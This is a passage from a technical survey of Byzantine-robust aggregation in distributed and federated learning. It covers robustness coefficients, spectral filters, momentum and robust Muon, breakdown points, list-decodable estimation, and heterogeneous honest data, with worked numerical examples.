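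### What κ measures, and MultiKrum

A rule that satisfies the inequality with κ = 2 also satisfies it with κ = 200, so a published coefficient may reflect a loose proof as much as the quality of the rule. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, remove this ambiguity by defining κ* as the smallest constant that works, which is the largest ratio of squared error to honest spread over all possible inputs. Finding κ* requires a proof that bounds it from above and an example input that bounds it from below.

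They apply this to Krum and to MultiKrum, which practitioners prefer but which had no such guarantee. (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues had bounded the error of a MultiKrum variant in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), under a different definition of robustness.) For n = 100 and f = 10, their formulas give a κ* between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum with m = 90. These ranges overlap, so they do not show which rule is more robust.

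A small change to the proof does settle it. MultiKrum keeps 90 vectors, of which up to 10 are bad, and drops an equal number of honest ones. Bareilles and colleagues bound the total deviation of the 80 or more honest vectors it keeps. But the honest vectors' deviations from their own mean sum to zero, so this total has the same length as the total deviation of the 10 or fewer that it drops, which has a much smaller bound. With the rest of the proof unchanged, the upper bound for MultiKrum becomes

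κ* ≤ [√(f/(n−f)) + √(f/(n−2f)) · (√2 + √(f/(n−f)))]²

This is 0.90 in the example, below Krum's lower bound of 1.2. It also shows that MultiKrum's coefficient is of order f/n when f is small, like that of the trimmed mean.

Bareilles and colleagues call κ* "an" optimal notion of robustness rather than "the" optimal one because users may care about more than closeness to the honest average. How closeness is measured also matters. The right-hand side of the inequality sums the variance over all coordinates, which can hide large differences between rules in high dimensions.

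### Trace against top eigenvalue

The honest vectors' average squared distance from their mean is the trace of their covariance, but a filter's error depends on the top eigenvalue. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) note in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* that the trace can be up to d times the top eigenvalue, so the median and trimmed mean satisfy the top-eigenvalue version of the inequality only with an extra factor of d in κ.

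Suppose 10 of n = 100 machines are Byzantine, and the honest gradients have d = 10,000 independent coordinates, each with variance 1. The trace of their covariance is 10,000, so even a rule with the best possible κ, which is 0.125 here, guarantees only an error of at most √(0.125 × 10,000), or about 35. A filter's error is of order √(ελ), where λ is the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but with so few vectors the sample variance is much larger in some directions by chance, and λ is about (1 + √(d/n))² = 121. The filter's bound is therefore about √(0.1 × 121) = 3.5 before constants.

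The gap is smaller once constants are included. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan's filter has a coefficient of [6f/(n−f)] · [1 + f/(n−2f)]², or 0.84. This makes its bound about 10, compared with 53 for the vector version of Huber's estimator.

The simple rules' actual errors can also be large. Krum returns a single machine's vector, and every honest vector lies about 100 from the average, so Krum is off by about 100 even when no machine is corrupted. If the Byzantine machines send huge positive values in every coordinate, the trimmed mean removes them, but it also removes the 10 smallest honest values. This shifts each coordinate by about 0.21, for a total distance of 21 across the 10,000 coordinates.

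All these errors are measured from the honest machines' average, which is about 10.5 from the true gradient because of sampling noise. An error of 3.5 would hardly matter compared with that noise. The trimmed mean's error is twice as large as the noise and can point in the same direction at every step.

### A filter that needs no variance bound

Sever and the earlier filters require the user to say how much variance is normal. The 2025 filter needs only the bound f:

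1. Give every vector a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted average, the weighted covariance and its top eigenvector v.
3. If the top eigenvalue is the smallest so far, store the average.
4. Let τᵢ be the squared deviation of vector i from the average along v, and let τ_max be the largest τᵢ among vectors that still have weight. Multiply the weight of each vector by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max.
5. While the weights sum to n − 2f or more, return to step 2. Otherwise return the stored average.

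Each round reduces at least one weight to zero, so there are at most about 2f rounds. The algorithm doesn't need to detect when to stop, because it keeps the best average found so far.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan tested the filter with ten honest machines that trained a network of 431,080 parameters to classify images of handwritten digits or clothing. The digit tests they highlight had five Byzantine machines, and the clothing tests had three. When the Byzantine machines trained on false labels, the filter reached about 90% accuracy on both tasks, almost the same as training without an attack. The best of the median, trimmed mean and geometric median reached just above 50%. MultiKrum matched the filter on clothing under this attack but did much worse on digits. When the Byzantine machines reversed their gradients, the filter again did best, with close to 80%.

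These tests suit the filter unusually well. To protect privacy, the training procedure added random noise of equal size to every gradient coordinate, which raises the trace far more than the top eigenvalue.

### Why the simpler rules are still in use

The usual explanation is the amount of computation required. The trimmed mean only sorts n numbers in each coordinate. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) reached the top-eigenvalue guarantee with a rule that examines every set of n − f vectors and averages the set with the smallest top eigenvalue. With 100 machines and f = 10, there are about 17 trillion sets. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) describes a choice between conventional rules that are efficient and theoretically optimal rules that require a prohibitive amount of computation.

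The 2025 filter weakens this argument. With an approximate eigenvector, it runs in time of order fnd·log d, while Krum needs about n²d operations to compare all pairs of vectors. In the example, the two running times are about equal. The geometric median also takes a lot of computation. In *Robust Training in High Dimensions via Block Coordinate Geometric Median Descent*, Acharya, Hashemi and colleagues consider it intractable for networks with tens of millions of parameters. They apply it only to the k coordinates in which the gradients are largest, and add what they left out to later steps.

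A filter's potential benefit is also smaller when there are few machines. The deviations of n − f honest vectors from their mean span at most n − f − 1 directions, so the top eigenvalue is at least the trace divided by n − f − 1. With 90 honest machines, replacing the trace by the top eigenvalue can reduce the bound on the squared error by a factor of at most 89, however large d is. With ten honest machines, the factor is at most nine, or three for the error itself, and the filter's larger constants can cancel much of that reduction.

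The gain also shrinks if the gradients vary mostly in a few directions. Gaucher and colleagues point out that the top-eigenvalue guarantee helps most when the variance is nearly equal in every direction. If all the variance lay along one line, the trace and the top eigenvalue would be equal, and a filter would gain no advantage from this guarantee.

### Filters inside distributed descent

Before the 2025 algorithm, Su and Xu (2019) developed theory for filter-based distributed descent in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*. Each machine computes a gradient on all its local data, and a filter by Steinhardt and colleagues combines the gradients. The method tolerates a constant fraction of Byzantine machines if the risk has positive curvature everywhere and the gradients' tails are not too heavy. The adversary may take over a different set of machines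 in each round.

With N examples in total, the distance to θ* falls to order √(f/N) + √(d/N) after about log N rounds. Without any Byzantine machines, the best possible error is of order √(d/N), so the attack doesn't change the order of the error as long as f is no larger than d. The √(f/N) term is this small because each machine averages N/n examples, which reduces the variance in any direction to order n/N. A filter's error from corruption is then of order √(f/n) · √(n/N) = √(f/N), plus sampling noise that the √(d/N) term already covers.

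For d = 10,000, f = 10 and N = 100 million, the two terms are 0.0003 and 0.01. An earlier method based on the geometric median of means had error of order √(df/N), or 0.03. Su and Xu's machines reuse the same data in every round, so θ depends on those data. Prasad and colleagues had avoided this dependence by using fresh batches. Su and Xu instead prove that the combined gradient is accurate at all permitted θ at once.

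Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, extended the approach to small random batches and to losses that are not convex. They tolerate up to a quarter of the machines being Byzantine. Their squared error is of order

D² + σ²/(bn) + ε′dσ²/(bn)

where D bounds the differences between the machines' data, σ² the noise from sampling examples, b is the batch size and ε′ is slightly larger than ε. Larger batches reduce the last two terms but not D².

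Even with filtering, the last term grows in proportion to the dimension d. With d = 10,000 and ε′ = 0.1, it is 1,000 times the ordinary sampling noise in the middle term, so the batches may have to be large. According to Data and Diggavi, Su and Xu's guarantee requires at least on the order of d² examples, while their own requires only dn, which is a hundred times fewer for the same d and 100 machines. But if all the data come from one distribution, Data and Diggavi's bound on the squared error is larger by a factor of n. They treat chance differences between the machines' data as if an adversary might have chosen them, so averaging over more machines doesn't reduce that part of the bound.

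Each machine can also send only k randomly chosen coordinates of its d-dimensional gradient. If k is at least the number of honest machines, this reduces communication by a factor of d/k without changing the order of the error or the speed of convergence.

### Small biases that add up

An attacker can shift the combined gradient using vectors that look normal. Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and 10 of 100 machines always send vectors shifted by 1 along it. In a single step, nobody can tell such a vector from an honest one that happens to fall that far from the mean. If the server accepts them all, they move the combined gradient by 0.1, about as much as the random noise in the average.

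But the shift has the same sign at every step, while the sign of the noise varies. Over 10,000 steps the noise adds up to about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 and the shift to 1,000, both multiplied by the step size. In a convex problem the true gradient eventually grows large enough to cancel the shift, but by then θ is away from the minimum. An aggregation rule that treats each step separately can't detect that the shift is persistent.

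Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, therefore have each machine send a running average of its gradients, its momentum:

m ← (1 − α)m + αg

where g is the latest gradient and α is a number between 0 and 1. If the noise is independent from step to step, averaging reduces its variance to α/(2 − α) of the original. For α = 0.1, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.23. A Byzantine vector shifted by 1 now lies more than four standard deviations out. To stay as well hidden as before, it can be shifted by only 0.23, which moves the combined vector by 0.023 per step.

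They combine momentum with centred clipping, which shortens each vector's difference from a starting guess to at most a fixed length before averaging. In their tests on a variety of attacks, the combination consistently outperformed the other methods. Accuracy hardly changed as they varied the clipping length from 0.1 to 1,000, and clipping could do well even without momentum. In theory, though, the right length depends on the honest vectors' variance, which the server doesn't know. Gaucher and colleagues designed their 2f-th-distance rule to avoid needing this variance.

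The theory of momentum relies on assumptions that Su and Xu do not make. In the analysis by Karimireddy and colleagues, the error from noise vanishes as training goes on, which appears to contradict a lower bound in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). That paper attributes the difference to two assumptions: the noise is independent in each round, and the same machines stay Byzantine throughout. If machines reuse a small data set, its sampling errors recur and do not average out. If the attacker moves from machine to machine, the history of a machine that is now honest may contain forged entries.

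### Robust Muon

Another drawback of momentum is that it averages gradients from places θ has already left. Recent experiments show how much this can matter. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) adapts the defence to Muon, a recent optimiser that has done well on large language models. Muon takes the momentum matrix for each weight matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1, or close to it, so every step has a fixed size. In the robust version, the machines send their momentum, the server combines it with a robust rule, and Muon turns the result into a step. Byzantine machines can still influence the direction of that step, but not its length.

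Their theorem bounds the average size of the gradient over the run and does not require the loss to be convex. The part of the bound due to sampling noise shrinks roughly as √α. Differences between the honest machines' data add a term that no choice of step size or α removes. The theorem assumes a rule whose accuracy can be measured in Muon's matrix norm, but the experiments averaged the vectors in random pairs and then took the ordinary geometric median of those averages.

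In the main experiment, 25 simulated machines, five of them Byzantine, trained an image classifier with 11 million parameters for 500 rounds. Under an attack that adapts to the training run, Muon reached 74.0% accuracy. The next best method, which uses only the sign of each momentum coordinate, reached 41.3%. Without an attack, their accuracies were 88.0% and 54.3%, so the attack lowered Muon's accuracy by 14 points and the sign method's by 13. Most of Muon's lead therefore came from learning faster in 500 rounds. The attack also harmed some classes more than others, and Muon's accuracy on its worst class fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

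For a fairer comparison, Malinovsky and colleagues started Muon and a method that only rescales each block of momentum to a fixed length from the same trained model, and ran each for another 200 rounds. Without an attack, Muon reached 91.4% accuracy and the rescaling method 90.8%. When attackers sent reversed gradients, the accuracies were 85.0% and 82.4%. Muon lost 1.9 points less, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.3. Under another attack, its advantage was 0.8 points and could have been chance. Muon's matrix step therefore seems to add a little robustness of its own.

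The effect of momentum depended strongly on α. Under the adaptive attack, Muon's accuracy was:

| Weight α of the latest gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 51.0% |
| 0.1 | 74.0% |
| 0.3 | 82.7% |
| 1 (no momentum) | 73.4% |

A moderate amount of averaging added nine points, but the setting used in the main experiment was hardly better than no momentum, and heavier averaging was much worse.

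They also trained a language model with 38 million parameters on children's stories, using seven honest machines and two that were either honest or Byzantine. They measured perplexity per byte, for which lower is better and 1 is perfect. Muon scored 1.875 without an attack and 1.938 under the most damaging one. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, scored 2.268 and 2.358, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent scored 5.04 and 8.04.

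Under the original, milder attacks, the geometric median made little difference, and a plain average matched or beat it in all twelve comparisons. Malinovsky and colleagues then built a stronger attack, which tries only four forged messages against the geometric median at each step and sends the most harmful. It reduced the plain average's accuracy from 88.7% to 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes, and the geometric median's from 88.1% to 36.5%.

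## When the corrupted share is near or above one half (2017 onwards)

Many theorems show that a method tolerates "a constant fraction" of outliers, but that fraction can be very small. It is about 3% in Sever's proof, although mean estimators can in principle tolerate any fraction below one half.

### Room for the inliers removed by mistake

Under the proofs for filtering, the filter may remove as many inliers as outliers. In the worst case it removes all εn outliers and εn inliers, which leaves a fraction 1 − 2ε of the data. This is 80% for ε = 0.1 but only 20% for ε = 0.4, and the mean of the remaining points can then be far from the mean of all the inliers.

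Outliers also shift the average, which makes the inliers' variance look larger. This effect grows with ε, so the variance at which the filter stops must rise too. A proof with loose bounds on these effects works only for small ε.

Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, did the accounting more tightly. Suppose the inliers' variance is at most σ² in every direction. They start with equal weights and lower each point's weight in proportion to its squared deviation along the worst direction, until no direction has variance above

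2(1 − ε)σ²/(1 − 2ε)²

This stopping level is 2.8σ² for ε = 0.1, 30σ² for ε = 0.4 and 2,550σ² for ε = 0.49. The stopping level and the final error, which is of order σ√ε/(1 − 2ε), are both finite for every ε below one half. The algorithm was already in common use, so the smaller corrupted fractions in earlier theorems came from limits in the proofs rather than in the algorithm.

### A limit that belongs to the algorithm

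Zhu and colleagues also studied descent on the weights when no weight may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n). They proved that every point where descent can stop gives a good estimate exactly when ε is below one third.

Suppose a third of the data lie at −1, a third at 0, and a third, the outliers, at 1,000, and no group can have more than half of the total weight. If descent starts with half the weight on 0 and half on 1,000, the average is 500. Both groups lie 500 from it, while the points at −1 lie 501 from it, so moving weight to −1 would raise the variance. Descent therefore stays where it is, with an error of about 500, and the adversary can make the error arbitrarily large. With ε = 0.3, descent can get stuck in this way only if the outliers lie within seven times the distance between the two groups of inliers.

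Starting from equal weights avoids this problem. The average is then 333, and the outliers, which are 667 away from it, lose weight fastest. Even from this start, the proof for descent with capped weights only works for corrupted shares up to one third, but Zhu and colleagues believe a better analysis would extend it to one half.

The same paper extends the filter's scores to generalised quasi-gradients. These give each example a score such that, if the average score under the current weights is no higher than the inliers' average score, the weights are nearly as good as weighting only the inliers. Nobody can check this condition directly because the inliers are unknown, but standard online-learning algorithms eventually do almost as well as any fixed weighting, including the one that keeps only inliers.

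For linear regression, this gives an excess squared error of order ε, compared with √ε for an earlier efficient method. But the theorem requires ε < 1/(200κ³), where κ² bounds the ratio of the inputs' fourth moment to their squared second moment in any direction. For normal inputs κ² is 3, so ε must be below 0.1%. The factor 200 comes from the inequalities in the proof, not from an attack that defeats the algorithm.

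### What a breakdown point of one half is worth

Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, point out that switching between estimators can raise a breakdown point to one half. For example, if an accurate estimator fails when the corrupted share ε reaches 0.1, one can use it below 0.1 and the geometric median above. They therefore prefer to ask how large ε can get before an estimator loses its good error rate.

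Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan (2022), in *Nearly minimax robust estimator of the mean vector*, handled corrupted shares up to one half without switching. Their method modifies recursive halving. At each stage it discards points too far from the geometric median and averages the rest in the directions with little excess variance. It then repeats this in the remaining directions, a share of 1/e (about 37%), chosen to minimise the error bound. The method needs at least an approximate covariance for the inliers and an upper bound on ε, but not its exact value. The error bound has an extra factor of √log d, which they suspect is an artefact of the proof.

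These are the fractions established for the main estimators:

| Estimator | Tolerates ε up to | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise and geometric medians | 1/2 | yes |
| Tukey's median | 1/3 | no |
| Dalalyan and Minasyan's iteratively reweighted mean | 0.28 | yes |
| Descent on capped weights, from any start | 1/3 | yes |
| Filter, from equal weights | 1/2 | yes |
| Bateni and colleagues' recursive method | 1/2 | yes |
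| Zhu and colleagues' regression filter, normal inputs | about 0.001 | yes |

### How fast the error grows

Comparing two explanations of the same data shows how large the error must become. In each, a share 1 − ε of the points is genuine, so at least a share 1 − 2ε is genuine in both. If a clean sample has variance at most σ², deleting a share 2ε of it moves its mean by at most σ√(2ε/(1 − 2ε)). The means under the two explanations can therefore differ by at most twice that, or 4σ for ε = 0.4 and 14σ for ε = 0.49. No estimator can improve on this order, but the argument doesn't provide a way to find a valid explanation among the possible subsets.

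Zhu and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could match this rate. Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024) gave one in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*. It runs in polynomial time and needs about d log d samples. They write the search for an explanation as a system of polynomial constraints and solve a convex relaxation of it. Earlier proofs bounded the part of the data on which the explanations disagree, which gives a poor bound when they disagree on almost everything. The new proof uses the overlap between explanations instead, and each step follows from the fact that squares are never negative, so the proof also holds for solutions of the relaxation.

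The rates below are for σ = 1 and omit constants and sampling error. The slower filter is a 2020 method by Hopkins, Li and Zhang.

| ε | Sum-of-squares, √(ε/(1−2ε)) | Zhu and colleagues' filter, √ε/(1−2ε) | Slower filter, √ε/(1−2ε)^(3/2) | Best for normal data, ε√log(e/(1−2ε)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 0.65 |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 35 | 247 | 1.1 |

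The last column comes from a result of October 2026. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, consider n samples from a normal distribution with known variance σ² in each of d independent coordinates. An adversary who knows the true mean and the estimator inspects the samples and replaces up to εn of them. Up to constants, the smallest achievable expected squared error is the larger of

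σ²d/(n(1 − 2ε)) and σ²ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε))

The first term is the ordinary sampling error with n(1 − 2ε) samples instead of n. To see why, let k = εn. The adversary leaves n − 2k samples alone and draws a rival mean that is as plausible as the true one, given those samples. It then replaces k of the other 2k samples with draws around the rival. The learner now has k samples supporting each mean, so it can rely only on the n − 2k untouched ones, which don't favour either.

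The second term would remain even with unlimited data. It grows slowly because normal distributions have thin tails. The adversary can make two distributions indistinguishable only if they overlap by at least 1 − 2ε, and the overlap of two normal distributions falls very fast as their means move apart.

With d = 10,000, n = 1,000,000 and σ = 1, both terms are about 0.012 at ε = 0.1. They are 0.5 and 1.2 at ε = 0.49, and 5 and 1.8 at ε = 0.499, so the shortage of usable samples matters more when ε is very close to one half. The theorem also covers means known to lie in certain sets. For example, if at most s coordinates of the mean are non-zero, s log(ed/s) replaces d in the first term.

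The estimator used to prove the upper bound is not practical. It builds a tree of candidate means, with finer spacing at each level. It compares candidates in pairs by checking which one is closer to at least half of the data, and moves down the tree from the winner at each level. The number of candidates to compare can grow exponentially with d, and Peng and Neykov give no guarantee on running time. The sum-of-squares method achieves the second term's order near one half, but the number of samples it needs is of order d raised to a multiple of log(1/(1 − 2ε)), and its running time is a similar power of the sample size.

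### Past one half: a list of answers

Suppose a third of the readings cluster around 0, a third around 100 and a third around 200, and only one cluster is genuine. Any single answer misses at least one of the three possible centres by 100 or more, and this error grows without limit as the clusters move further apart. A list of all three centres must include the right one.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, showed that this works in high dimensions and for general convex losses. In list-decodable learning, an idea that Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, the algorithm returns a short list of candidates and guarantees that at least one is accurate. Let α = 1 − ε be the share of inliers, which may now be well below one half. The method is:

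1. Give each example a weight of 1 and its own parameter vector θᵢ.
2. Choose all these vectors, and an ellipsoid centred on the origin that contains them, to minimise the weighted sum of the losses ℓ(θᵢ; zᵢ) plus a penalty on the ellipsoid's size. Its size is the sum of its squared semi-axes.
3. If the size is at most 6r²/α, where r is the radius of the permitted set of parameters, stop.
4. Otherwise, for each example, find the average of at least αn/2 of the vectors that fits it best. Record how much the example's loss rises when this average replaces θᵢ.
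5. Reduce each weight in proportion to that rise and return to step 2.

Because every example has its own vector, an outlier can affect the inliers' vectors only by stretching the ellipsoid. Steps 4 and 5 limit the stretching. An inlier resembles many other examples, so an average of their vectors fits it nearly as well as its own vector does. Such an average fits an isolated outlier with a steep loss badly, so the outlier loses weight. Charikar and colleagues prove that the inliers keep at least half of their total weight.

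The final ellipsoid contains a parameter vector whose excess risk is of order σr/√α, where σ² bounds the variance of the inliers' gradients in any direction. The ellipsoid is thin in most directions. For α = 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions, its size is at most 60r², compared with 10,000r² for a ball of radius r.

The theorem for turning the ellipsoid into a list assumes that each single-example loss has curvature at least μ in every direction. Under this assumption, the vectors that fit the inliers gather around the solution θ*. The algorithm clusters the vectors, runs again on each cluster and returns one candidate per cluster. It returns at most 2/α candidates, and the best one is within order (σ/μ)√(log(2/α)/α) of θ*. For mean estimation, μ is 1, and a single candidate is enough once α reaches 0.51. The error doesn't vanish as α approaches 1, so a filter is better when there are few outliers.

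Ordinary linear regression fails the curvature condition because the squared loss on one example is flat in every direction perpendicular to that example's input. The ellipsoid guarantee still applies to linear regression, but for logistic classification it can be too weak to be useful. Charikar and colleagues give an example where the bound is of order 1/√α, while a model that ignores its inputs has a loss of only log 2, or about 0.69.

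### Choosing from the list with trusted data

A few examples known to be genuine can identify the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning, and expect about log m trusted examples to be enough for a list of m candidates. With two candidate means, one can project the trusted points onto the line between them and choose the candidate closer to the average of the projected points. The number of examples grows with log m because a longer list requires more comparisons. By contrast, estimating a mean in 10,000 dimensions to within one standard deviation from trusted data alone would take about 10,000 examples.

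Sometimes one trusted example is enough, even without a list. If the loss depends on θ only through θ·x and changes at a bounded rate, its value on one trusted example is a fair guide to the risk throughout the ellipsoid, because the ellipsoid has few long directions. The excess risk is again of order r/√α, with a factor that depends on the spread of the inputs and the allowed failure probability.

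For normal data, later algorithms reduced the list's error to order √log(1/α), which is the best possible with a list whose length is polynomial in 1/α. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can achieve any error s > 0. With variance 1 in every direction, the necessary and sufficient length is

m = exp(constant × log²(1/α)/s²)

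which doesn't depend on the dimension. (The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ.)

The proof bounds the number of means that could explain the data. A mean is plausible if the data's density is everywhere at least α times that of the normal distribution around it. Each point of space belongs to the region of its nearest plausible mean, and qᵢ is the probability that the normal distribution around mean i gives to its own region. The data have total mass 1, so the qᵢ sum to at most 1/α. If the means are far apart, each qᵢ is at least one half, so there are at most 2/α means. If they are only s apart, the regions hold less probability, but a geometric inequality for normal distributions shows that the sum would still exceed 1/α if the list had more than m means.

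The list grows quickly as s shrinks. For α = 0.25, setting the unknown constant to 1 gives 7 candidates at s = 1, about 2,200 at s = 0.5 and more than 10⁸³ at s = 0.1. Chen, Compton and colleagues highlight an error of 0.01 in polynomial time, but at that accuracy the formula gives a number with more than 8,000 digits. The time is polynomial only in d, with α and s fixed. It is of order d^(O(log m)) plus a term that is doubly exponential in log m, up to logarithmic factors. (One statement of the theorem has a smaller second term, but the sample it requires would take longer than that to read.)

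Choosing from the list takes far fewer trusted examples, on the order of (log m)/s². For α = 0.25 and s = 0.5, that is about 31, ignoring constant factors, compared with 40,000 when using trusted data alone in 10,000 dimensions.

### Samples with known but unequal corruption rates

Trusted examples are an extreme case of data from sources of different quality. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) lets each sample i be corrupted with its own probability pᵢ, which the user knows at least to within a constant factor. The adversary may choose the outliers after seeing the clean data.

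A simple strategy is to pick a threshold t, ignore every sample with pᵢ above t, and treat the rest as if they all had corruption rate t. If N(t) samples remain, the squared error with the best threshold is of order

min over t of [k/N(t) + t²]

For data in a ball of radius 1, k is 1. For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, k is the dimension d, provided the minimum is below some constant. Raising t adds more samples but also more corruption.

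Suppose 1,000 samples have a corruption rate of 1% and another million have a rate of 20%. For bounded data, the error is 0.0011 using only the first group and 0.04 using all the samples, so it is better to ignore the million. For normal data in 100 dimensions, the error is 0.10 using only the first group and 0.04 using all the samples, so it is better to include the million.

For bounded data, a weighted average is enough, because an outlier inside the ball can shift the average only by a limited amount. Chaudhuri and colleagues compute the weights in nearly linear time. The weights fall steadily as pᵢ rises and reach zero at a cut-off. For normal data, where outliers can lie anywhere, they use a weighted version of Tukey's median, which is hard to compute in high dimensions.

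Thresholding is optimal up to constants for bounded data and for one-dimensional normal data. For normal data in d dimensions, and for linear regression with normal inputs, the lower bound on the squared error is smaller by a factor of √d. In the example with 100 dimensions, a better method might therefore reduce the squared error from 0.04 to 0.004.

Thresholding can be far from optimal in semi-verified learning, where a few trusted samples accompany a large dataset that is mostly corrupt. It either keeps only the trusted samples, which gives an error that grows with the dimension, or also admits data with a corruption rate near 1. Charikar and colleagues' method uses the mostly corrupt data to narrow down the candidate estimates and the trusted samples to choose among them, and its error doesn't grow with the dimension.

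## Honest data that differ: a lower breakdown point (2020 onwards)

Hospitals that train a shared model treat different kinds of patients. A children's hospital in a network of general hospitals sends unusual gradients even if its records are accurate, and the server cannot directly distinguish it from an attacker.

Suppose 100 machines fit a linear model with two parameters, and ten of them are Byzantine. Of the 90 honest machines, 80 belong to general hospitals, whose data carry information only about the first parameter. The other ten belong to children's hospitals, whose data carry information only about the second. If θ is off by a in the first parameter and b in the second, the general hospitals send the gradient (a, 0) and the children's hospitals send (0, b). The trimmed mean drops the ten largest and ten smallest values in each coordinate. Even if the Byzantine machines copy the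 general hospitals, the trimmed mean discards every non-zero value in the second coordinate, so the second parameter never moves.

A better rule can't solve the problem, because the Byzantine machines can behave exactly like ten children's hospitals whose patients respond differently to treatment. Ten machines then support one value of the second parameter, ten support another, and the other 80 have no information about it, so attackers who control a tenth of the machines supply half of the relevant evidence.

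### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

The first repairs made the honest vectors more alike before a robust rule combined them. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced attacks that got past the defences of the time by exploiting differences between the honest vectors. In one of them, called mimic, all the Byzantine machines copy the same honest machine. The copied machine's data then count several times, even though every message matches one that an honest machine sent.

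Their remedy, bucketing, has four steps:

1. Shuffle the n vectors.
2. Divide them into buckets of s vectors each.
3. Average the vectors in each bucket.
4. Apply a robust rule to the n/s averages.

In the earlier example, 49 honest machines send 0 and 51 send 1, so the median is 1 although the mean is 0.51. If the server first averages random pairs, about half the pairs contain one 0 and one 1, so the median of the pair averages is almost always ½. The random pairs in Malinovsky and colleagues' Muon experiments were buckets of this kind. Bucketing takes almost no extra computation.

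Bucketing lowers the tolerance for corruption. One Byzantine vector is enough to control the average of its bucket, so with buckets of two, ten Byzantine machines out of 100 can corrupt ten buckets out of 50. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that this reduces a breakdown point of one half to a quarter in the worst case. Allouah and colleagues also found that the shuffle sometimes puts similar vectors together, and then the averages differ as much as the original vectors did. Attackers can do the most damage at those steps.

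Their own method, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance:

1. For each vector, find the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. Replace the vector with the average of those n − f vectors.
3. Apply a robust rule to the n mixed vectors.

In the same example with f = 10, each 0 becomes the average of 49 zeros and 41 ones, or 0.46, and each 1 becomes 0.57. The median is now 0.57 instead of 1. There are still n vectors, and at most f come from Byzantine machines, so the corrupted share does not rise. If a robust rule has coefficient κ, adding mixing gives a coefficient of order (f/n)(κ + 1). Mixing therefore gives Krum and the medians the best possible order, which they lack on their own. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, mixing had a consistently lower error relative to the honest spread than bucketing did.

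According to Wang and colleagues, the known bound shows an improvement from mixing only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is less than one ninth for every κ. For the geometric median with ten Byzantine machines out of 100, the proven κ is 5.06, including constants. The threshold is then 9.5%, so ten machines are slightly too many for the bound to show an improvement. Mixing also requires computing the distances between all pairs of vectors, as Krum does.

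Neither method helps the children's hospitals. After bucketing in pairs or mixing, the trimmed mean still returns zero in the second coordinate.

### A uniform bound fails for least squares

A convergence proof needs a limit on how much honest gradients can differ. Early papers assumed that their average squared distance from their own mean is at most G² at every θ. Data and Diggavi's D² is such a bound.

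Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that this assumption fails even for a tiny regression. Two honest machines hold one example each, and the loss is ½(θx − y)². The first machine has x = 1 and y = 0, and the second has x = 0 and y = 1. Their gradients are θ and 0, with mean θ/2, so the average squared distance from the mean is θ²/4. No finite G² can bound this for all θ.

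Restricting θ to a bounded set makes G² finite, but it can still be enormous. Allouah and colleagues tried this on digit classification, estimating G² along a straight line from the solution to a point where every parameter was 10,000. The resulting error bound was far too large to be useful.

They used (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity instead, a condition already common in the theory of distributed training without attackers. Let Lᵢ be the loss on machine i and L_H the average loss of the honest machines. At every θ,

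(1/(n−f)) Σ_honest ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

G bounds the disagreement that remains at the solution, where the average gradient is zero, and B bounds how fast the disagreement grows away from the solution. In the two-machine example, the disagreement, θ²/4, equals the squared length of the average gradient, so G = 0 and B² = 1 are enough. G and B have the same roles as b and a, respectively, in Prasad and colleagues' analysis of robust gradient descent.

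### The breakdown point is at most 1/(2 + B²)

Under this condition, Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a finite error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Below that limit, every algorithm still has an excess loss of at least

(1/8μ) · f·G²/(n − (2 + B²)f)

on some problem that satisfies the condition. With B² = 0, the limit is the familiar one half. With B² = 2 it is a quarter. The table shows the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f), which multiplies G² in the error floor, for 100 machines:

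| B² | Limit on f/n | f = 1 | f = 4 | f = 10 | f = 20 | f = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.17 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 0.011 | 0.067 | no bound | no bound | no bound |
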